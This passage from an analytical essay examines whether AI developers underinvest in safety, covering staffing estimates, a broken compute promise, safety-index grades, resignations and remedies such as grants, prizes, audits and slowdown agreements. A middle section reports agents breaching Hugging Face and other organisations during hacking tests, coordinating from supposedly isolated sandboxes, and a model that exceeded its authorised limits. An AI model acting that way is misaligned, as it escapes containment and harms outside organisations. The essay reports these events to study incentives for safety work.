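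If Glass.ai missed two-thirds of the safety staff, the true share would be about 10%. The share would also be higher if safety staff were compared only with researchers, because the 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and finance. If 4,000 of them do technical work, the 373 safety staff would be about 9% of that group. It seems safe to conclude that most staff at these companies work on something other than safety, but that would be true of any company that sells a product.

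The companies could settle much of this by publishing their own numbers. The Future of Life Institute asked them how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure. It reported "10+" staff and said they worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round a model's refusals.

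Job advertisements are public and easy to count, but Epoch AI, a research group that has studied the leading developers' vacancies, warns that they show the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it already has. A team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing, newly formed, or losing people.

### The promise of 20%

Safety researchers may also need computing power, which is expensive and also wanted by product teams. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years.

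OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023, which was less than a fifth of everything it would use. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then and used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years. The team's 20 units would be 1.3% of the total. Even so, the promise was unusually specific.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing the team received, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was. Less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

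The episode fits the incentive argument quite well. OpenAI's reputation improved when it made the promise, but it could not use the chips it gave the team to train or run products. Breaking the promise later brought bad publicity, but that risk evidently wasn't enough to make the company keep it. The promise would have been harder to break if OpenAI had published accounts of the chips it gave the team.

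The share of computing that a company devotes to safety would be an imperfect measure of its safety work, even if it were public. Some interpretability research needs only small models, so a low share does not necessarily mean neglect. A company could also report a high share by counting all its training from human feedback as safety work, though it would do most of that training anyway to sell chatbots.

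Spending on outside researchers is easier to check, though small. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund that a British government institute set up for independent research. Google DeepMind has a fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. The Future of Life Institute found no such grant programme at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies it examined.

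### Grading what companies do

The institute's index tries to judge the quality of a company's safety practices as well as the effort behind them. For the edition of July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June. They used American college grades, from A+ (4.3 points) down to F (0). The four highest-ranked companies did as follows:

| | Overall | Sharing information | Current harms | Existential safety |
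|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry as a whole was weakest in "existential safety", which refers to preparations for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, including research and plans for keeping control of them.

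The leading companies do better on harms that users notice than on disasters that might happen once and hurt everyone, which is roughly what economic theory predicts. But the existential-safety grades may also be low because the problem is hard. The reviewers graded against fixed standards, and an A requires a comprehensive strategy with measurable safeguards. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to write such a strategy, however much a company spends.

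OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after OpenAI's own staff were using the model widely. If a model can cause harm from inside the company, tests that finish at that stage come too late.

The index has limits, most of which the institute admits. Companies control most of the evidence, so a secretive company with good practices may get the same grade as a careless one. The institute can't check individual claims, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each item. One item asks whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Reasonable people disagree about that call, and a company that intends to build such a system is unlikely to sign it. The grades are therefore more useful for comparing companies than for measuring how far any of them falls short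 of the best amount of safety work.

### Staff who leave

If companies reward safety work badly, we would expect safety staff to earn less than similar colleagues, win fewer promotions or leave more often. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to compare pay or promotions. Most of the evidence is about departures, and much of that is personal testimony.

By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) had left, according to a former researcher quoted in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). This figure would be more informative alongside the departure rate for capabilities researchers, since rival companies were trying to recruit both groups.

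A company can also lose a safety researcher without the field losing their work. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he planned to continue his research on using AI to help with alignment. The 2024 report on the broken promise argued that a reputation for safety was helping companies attract talent. If so, a company that treats its safety researchers badly puts itself at a disadvantage when they join a competitor. This gives it a private incentive to treat them well, of the kind that should be weak if safety is a public good.

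Several more people left in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers responsible for safeguards publicly leaving OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. The newsletter Memorandum summarised the cases, which differ considerably. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned with a warning about global risks. Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI and criticised its advertising plans. OpenAI dismissed a vice-president of product policy after disagreements over an "adult mode" for its chatbot, and disbanded its Mission Alignment team.

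These cases show conflicts over what companies sell and how fast they move, but not that the companies underpaid safety staff or refused them promotion. Closing a team also doesn't necessarily end its work, because its members may continue it elsewhere in the company.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation attracted the most attention, didn't work on safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His post announcing that he had left Anthropic received 159 million views, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Robert O'Callahan left Google, where he had helped to design faster and cheaper AI chips, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His case appears in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a commentary that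 strongly favours slowing AI down.

The resignations of Coxon and O'Callahan are evidence that some well-rewarded capabilities staff will give up their jobs because of danger to other people. They don't show how companies treat safety researchers, and two resignations are too few to slow an industry down.

Resignation letters are a poor sample of staff opinion, because someone who leaves out of fear has more reason to write one than a colleague who thinks the safety team has plenty of money. But unhappy staff may also be unable to speak. OpenAI made employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and in 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to confidentiality agreements in an open letter, which Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found short on details.

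### Promises dropped and training paused

Written policies are firmer evidence than testimony, and in 2026 they changed as one would expect if companies were racing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development on its own if its safeguards weren't adequate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a weaker promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do.

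The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every company may relax its rules when a rival does, one careless developer can lead the rest to lower their standards.

The change has some merit. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and achieve little. If Anthropic would never have kept its promise under pressure, a weaker promise is at least more honest. The new policy also added a regular outside review of whether the company follows its procedures. Anthropic's board and an independent trust must now approve any decision to go ahead that is made largely because rivals would create most of the danger anyway.

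But promises that depend on other companies work only if somebody can coordinate the companies. By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The institute points out that all three wanted several companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first or defined what should trigger a pause.

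Two AI companies then paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The incident made multi-agent safety, on which Delaney and colleagues had found no papers, a practical problem.

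For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August. After finding that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Reuters, in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

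These steps cost the companies time and money, so they are better evidence of commitment than a policy document. The 150 engineers outnumber the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic in March, but the two figures measure different things. Security work protects a company's secrets as well as the public, and customers will pay for reliability and privacy. An engineer who repairs a login system isn't researching how to control a more capable model.

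The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it shelved, on 3 September. The companies seem to have been willing to lose a few weeks, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead over their competitors.

### Did the incidents make the risk more expensive?

Before the summer, a company that ran its tests carelessly imposed most of the risk on other people. The incidents may have given such a company more to lose. Suppose a pause costs a company $300 million and another break-in would cost it $3 billion in lost customers, legal claims and stricter rules. The pause is worthwhile for the company if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 10 percentage points. If the company expected a break-in to cost it only $1 billion, the pause would have to lower the chance by more than 30 points.

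There are signs that political pressure over AI risk grew. thezvi describes politicians holding hearings and asking for urgent meetings with people who warn about AI. In polling he reproduces, 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But the same pollster found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, roughly level with crime, so a politician could still ignore it.

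*The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an October Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI said that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is right, the companies recognize that a disaster would hurt them. But part of the planning was about influencing the laws that would follow, and a company can spend money on that without making a disaster less likely.

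The timing of the pauses doesn't prove that cost motivated them. The break-in also taught OpenAI that its agents were more dangerous than it had thought, and people who care about safety would have stopped to investigate even if no outsider had noticed. Comparing how companies respond to public incidents and to private ones of similar seriousness would best separate the two motives, but companies seldom disclose the private ones.

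The shelved release comes closest to such a case, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before any customer had used the model. It is still a weak test, since OpenAI was under close scrutiny by then and had good commercial reasons to delay. An agent that goes beyond its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, because customers have to trust it with their computers.

The incidents also made only part of the risk fall on the developer responsible, because new laws or a loss of public trust would hurt every developer, including the more careful ones.

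Even the private part depended on somebody tracing the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. If nobody had traced the attack, OpenAI would have faced little public pressure to change its training.

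## Ways to change the rewards and how well they work

A charity that thinks AI research neglects safety can offer grants or prizes. A government can do the same, and it can also pass laws or make agreements with other governments. These remedies address different premises of the claim, and most of the evidence about them comes from outside AI:

| Remedy | What it changes | Premise it addresses | Best evidence so far |
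|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Researchers' money | Capabilities research earns more | Biomedicine |
| Prizes and conference tracks | Researchers' credit | Capabilities research earns more | 19 scientific disciplines |
| Required spending | The amount of safety work, whatever the rewards | Companies follow the rewards | None |
| Audits | The cost of being careless | Capabilities research earns more | Theory |
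| Joint projects | Who pays | Producers keep little of the benefit | One small AI programme |
| Agreements to slow down | What each company can expect of its rivals | Producers keep little of the benefit | Theory, and what AI companies say and do |

Grants and prizes work only if researchers respond to rewards, which is also the third premise of the claim. If researchers hardly respond, new rewards will achieve little, but the existing ones can't have kept many people out of safety research either.

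### Paying scientists to change topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually let scientists propose their own projects, but sometimes it set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared each topic with scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied. Scientists who apply to study something unfamiliar must want the grant enough to accept the trouble of changing direction, so Myers could use the applications to estimate how large that trouble is.

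It takes a lot of money to get scientists to change what they study. Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an account of the research for general readers, says a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change what she studies by 30%. No common NIH grant pays that much. An early draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a qualitatively small change at an extra $1 million a year. The two estimates measure change on different scales, so the $4 million is best treated as a rough guide.

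Scientists' familiarity with the topic affected applications far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose past work was closest to the topic affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

Moving 100 scientists into AI safety at $4 million each would cost $400 million, about what the largest charitable funder gave to the whole field in 2025. That money would pay for their research as well as persuade them to switch, and Myers found that targeted grants may attract scientists productive enough to more than justify the extra expense. But the change may not last. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more and moved closer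 to the chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

Changing topic probably costs less in AI than in biomedicine. A biologist who takes up a new disease may need new equipment and years of training. Someone who trains language models can use the same computers and much of the same code to study how the models fail. Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from authors with no visible tie to a safety organisation, and it's very unlikely that anyone paid them $4 million each. The biomedical figure may be a better guide to topics further from ordinary machine learning.

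Myers's results also weaken the claim that rewards steer researchers away from safety work. If a large grant does little to change an established scientist's choice of topic, a modest difference in citations probably does little too. Rewards would then matter mostly to students choosing their first topic, and a funder might do better to pay for doctoral places than to try to persuade professors to switch.

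### Money that allows for failure

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) ask whether more patient funding leads to bolder science. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, appoints scientists for five years and usually renews their appointments at least once. They can abandon a project that isn't working, and those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project, often for three years, and a scientist with few results at the end may not get another.

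The study compared 69 HHMI scientists with 348 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This supports the idea that they took more risks, because if HHMI had merely picked rising stars, those scientists should have had more successes without more failures.

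The two groups did about equally well for the first three years, so a safety funder who copied HHMI and checked the results after three years might conclude that the money had made no difference.

HHMI also gives its scientists more money, more prestige and better feedback, so the comparison can't show how much its patience contributed. HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH scientists. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to isolate the effects of a grant's size and length by asking American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their work. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Changing the size or length by 15–30%, about as much as a real funder might, changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by one or two percentage points. These changes had no detectable effect on professors'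 willingness to make their work more accurate or reliable.

These answers were about hypothetical money, but they are more consistent with the HHMI results than they might seem. HHMI changes many things at once for scientists who are already successful. Giving a young safety researcher without a permanent post a fourth year of funding changes much less, and she still has to find her next job. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year, so a funder who offered long, small grants might attract people unusually keen on slow work.

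### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is one of the clearest tests of whether public money can draw researchers into safety. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about one in thirteen of those submitted. The average grant was therefore around £450,000.

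According to AISI's *How to apply*, reviewers asked whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its proposal with help from an assigned expert, who did not sit on the panel that made the final assessment.

The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour and will apply the same tools to controlling AI. Each project could receive at most £1 million, much less than Myers's $4 million. But Bergemann and Morris may not have had to change direction very far, since they are keeping their usual methods. A funder with a limited budget could look for more people whose skills already suit a neglected problem.

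The Alignment Project pays its researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. HHMI does nearly the opposite. Milestones protect public money and make it harder for a team to spend a safety grant on other work. They also discourage researchers from dropping a failing plan for a better one, as Capecchi did. A large university can easily wait a month for its money, but a small independent group may struggle. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

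A student who must choose a topic for the next four or five years also can't rely on a fund that may open only once. In February 2026, AISI promised that applications for a second round would open in the summer. By August, AISI said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The government has since promised AISI an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but much of that could go to AISI's own tests of AI models rather than to outside researchers.

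The 800 applications suggest that a lack of money, and not only a lack of interest, was holding some researchers back. They don't show how many winners would have done similar work without the funding. AISI could find out by following the teams that narrowly won and those that narrowly lost, much as Myers did with NIH applicants.

### Prizes

A prize costs less than a research programme and may influence people who never win it. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes that scientists won about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They counted a topic as prizewinning if a winner had published at least ten papers on it, which gave 11,539 topics. They matched each one with five other topics in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years.

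Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were ahead on every measure:

| Measure | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Scientists who stayed with the topic | 55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% |
| Leading scientists from the discipline | 47% |

Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time, so prizes may reach the students whose choices are easiest to change. In the part of the sample where Jin and colleagues could check, NIH funding didn't explain the growth.

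This is the most encouraging evidence for changing credit, but Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal. Prize committees try to reward important work, and they may notice that a topic is about to grow quickly before its publication record shows it, which matching on past growth can't rule out. About 40% of the prizewinning topics grew no faster than their matches.

A 40% lead after ten years is small compared with AI safety's recent growth, which happened without a famous prize. Safety's share of papers at the three big machine-learning conferences rose about eightfold between 2022 and 2026. A prize might do more for a small topic within safety, such as monitoring models in use, than for the field as a whole.

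Jin and colleagues found larger effects for prizes that rewarded recent work or belonged to a single discipline. Offering any prize money predicted only 1.9% more growth in citations, compared with 5.3% for belonging to one discipline. A funder who wants to raise the prestige of safety research may therefore get more from a respected annual award for new papers than from a very large cash prize. Conferences can also create a separate track for safety papers, as AAAI has done for alignment, so that reviewers who know the subject judge them. It is unclear whether hiring committees value a paper from such a track as highly as one from the main programme.

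Large prizes make more sense as payment for solving a stated problem. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments could use prizes to support safety research alongside ordinary grants. Suppose a government offers $100 million for a solution, and each attempt costs $2 million. A group that cares only about the average return will enter if its chance of winning is above 2%. If someone is sure to win and all groups are equally likely to, up to 50 will enter, and the government pays only the winner.

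Most groups can't spend $2 million and then wait to see if they win a prize, because they have salaries to pay. The government also has to define in advance what would count as a solution. It can do that for a narrow technical problem, but nobody knows how to define "an AI that will remain under human control". A prize for the highest safety score would have all the problems of measuring safety.

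In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for promising ideas instead of finished solutions. It asked for ways to make a model report the information it has learned, received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, according to its announcement *ELK prize results*. The organisers could judge unfinished ideas because they were experts on the problem, but entrants had to trust their judgement.

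### When the label becomes valuable

New prestige for safety research gives researchers a reason to relabel their existing work as safety research. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, a prize that added 10 units of credit for safety raised the number in safety from 10 to about 18, assuming the eight newcomers changed their work. Suppose instead that 20 of the capabilities researchers do work close enough to safety to rename it. Eight of them rename their projects, everyone again earns 1.1 units, and nobody has a reason to switch. The number of people counted as safety researchers rises by 80%, but the amount of safety research stays the same.

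Grants are open to the same problem, and it can be hard to spot because honest applicants may propose similar work. One of the Alignment Project's grants went to a Stanford group whose new training method should make it easier to predict how a model will turn out. The group will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. If the work succeeds, it will help both safety and capabilities, so calling it relabelling would be unfair. But a less scrupulous applicant could use almost the same words to describe a project that only makes training faster.

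Prize committees could ask entrants to measure how much a method improves general capability, as "Safetywashing" proposes for research papers. This would filter out the most obvious cases of capabilities work relabelled as safety, but it would require extra experiments. Relabelling may also do some good. A researcher who relabels her project to win a grant has to cite safety researchers and will meet them at workshops, and she may become interested in their problems.

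### A third of the budget

A simpler approach is to require a minimum amount of safety work. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. If a government enforced this, companies would have to do the work even without pressure from customers or rivals.

The effect of a one-third target for safety spending depends on which work counts as safety. Suppose a company spends $9 billion a year on AI research, including $300 million on keeping future models under control, $2 billion on training its chatbot on human feedback, and $700 million on security and reliability. If all three count, the company already meets the target and doesn't have to change anything. If only the $300 million counts, it has to spend ten times as much on that work.

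Neither definition is obviously right. Training on human feedback makes models safer, but a company would pay for most of it anyway. If a government excluded anything that also improves the product, a company that found a cheap way to make its models both safer and more useful would get no credit for it.

A strict definition would also run into a shortage of specialists. If every large company had to increase its safety research tenfold within a year, they would compete for the same few people and push up their pay. Higher pay would eventually attract more students, which is partly the aim, but at first much of the money would buy the same work at a higher price.

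A company could also meet the target by relabelling capabilities research as product engineering, so that it no longer counts in the research budget. Or it could cut capabilities research, which people who think AI is advancing too fast would welcome.

The one-third figure doesn't come from a cost-benefit calculation like the one Jones attempted. The right share could be higher or lower, and would probably change as problems got solved. There is also no evidence on how such a rule would work, since companies have been unwilling even to say how many of their staff work on safety.

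### Compulsory audits

Audits focus on what a company's precautions achieve, so nobody has to decide which spending counts as safety. Illinois's SB 315 is an attempt to make audits compulsory. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and fixed the problems they revealed. Audits also create a market for good tests, so a researcher who invents one may find it easier to fund her next project.

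The threat of a penalty has to outweigh the gain from cutting corners. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to rush a release, a company gained $3 billion by rushing while its rival was careful. If auditors catch a rushed release with probability q and the penalty is F, caution pays when

q × F > $3 billion.

To deter rushed releases, the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion if auditors catch half of them, and $30 billion if they catch one in ten. No ordinary fine is that large, but losing customers can add to the penalty. If auditors publish their findings, a hospital can see which developer skipped its tests, and the lost business may hurt that developer more than the fine. Publication helps most with faults that customers care about and least with dangers to other people.

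An auditor hired by the company has the same reason to be lenient as the outside testers it already pays. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. But even an independent auditor can only apply the tests that exist. She can confirm that a company carried out its plan for controlling a very capable model, though she may not be able to tell whether the plan would work.

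### Paying together

If the problem is that each company pays the full cost of its safety research but gets only a small part of the benefit, the companies could fund the research jointly. In the earlier example of ten companies, each was 7.6 units better off when they all decided alone, and 40 units better off when they split the cost of the best amount of research. They could sign a contract that requires each company to pay 40 units, but only if all ten sign. Each company would sign if it expected that the scheme would end without it.

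However, the others may not carry out the threat. If one company refuses, the best amount for the remaining nine is 324 units, at a cost of 36 each. Each gains 72, for a net gain of 36. This is much better than going back to 7.6, so the nine would rather continue without the company that refused. That company also gains 72 but pays nothing. Every company would therefore like to be the one left out, and there may be no agreement while each waits for the others to join.

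Governments can avoid this problem by funding safety work from taxes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper, proposes an international safety project modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Countries would share the cost, and companies would supply computing power and access to their models. A single large laboratory could also run experiments that a university can't afford.

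The paper acknowledges that companies may not want to share their most valuable models with outsiders, partly because someone could steal them. It also acknowledges that if the project hired safety researchers away from AI companies, fewer would work where the most dangerous systems are built. CERN is also an imperfect comparison, since no company loses money when physicists publish a discovery about particles.

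The Alignment Project is a small version of the idea. Its supporters include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Fierce competitors can therefore pay into the same fund, at least when the sums are small and good publicity is certain. Google, Meta and xAI aren't listed as supporters, though they will be able to use whatever the researchers publish. This looks like free riding, although Google DeepMind has its own research fund.

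### Agreeing to slow down

Extra research can't by itself stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

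The letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It doesn't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi strongly endorses the request and likewise reads it as preparation for later coordination.

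Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that any company slowing down alone would lose out. On this reading, the signatories want a commitment that would bind their rivals as well as themselves. That is a reasonable request from someone who believes that every company would be better off if all were careful, but that her own would lose by being careful alone.

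An employee gives up very little by signing a letter, so her signature is better evidence of what she expects than of what her company would give up. The leading companies could also have a selfish reason to want a slowdown, if it kept smaller rivals from catching up. Both motives could be present, and we can't tell from the letter which is stronger.

The requested tools could help companies stay cautious, because the models of racing companies suggest that caution is easier to sustain when each company can see what the others did. A promise not to start a large training run is worth little if nobody can check whether a rival has secretly started one. Finding a way to check is a research problem that a single government could pay to solve. It would then have to persuade other countries to accept the inspections, which may be harder.

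Governments can already delay individual models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials judged its capabilities similar. These cases show that one country can restrain its own companies, but the letter concerns the whole frontier of AI development.

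Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict, since admitting evaluators harms a company much less than losing its lead. Altman's quick response is still encouraging, because companies that can see what their rivals do may copy cautious steps as well as reckless ones.

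Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a slowdown and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). If companies delay dangerous models without an agreement, the dilemma is weaker than the letter assumes. But a company may not have enough reason to delay a model when most of the danger falls on other people.

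President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026). One argument for this position is that a country that slows down may lose its lead to a less careful one. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that also covers the rival, unless the rival can cheat undetected.

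Slowing down also delays whatever good AI would do. Suppose that better AI would save a million lives a year through new medicines, and that an agreement delays it by six months. Those medicines would have prevented 500,000 deaths in that time. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points. That reduction is so small that anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously and thinks the extra time would be useful should accept the delay, though someone who thinks the risk is a fantasy, or that companies would learn nothing in those six months, should refuse it.
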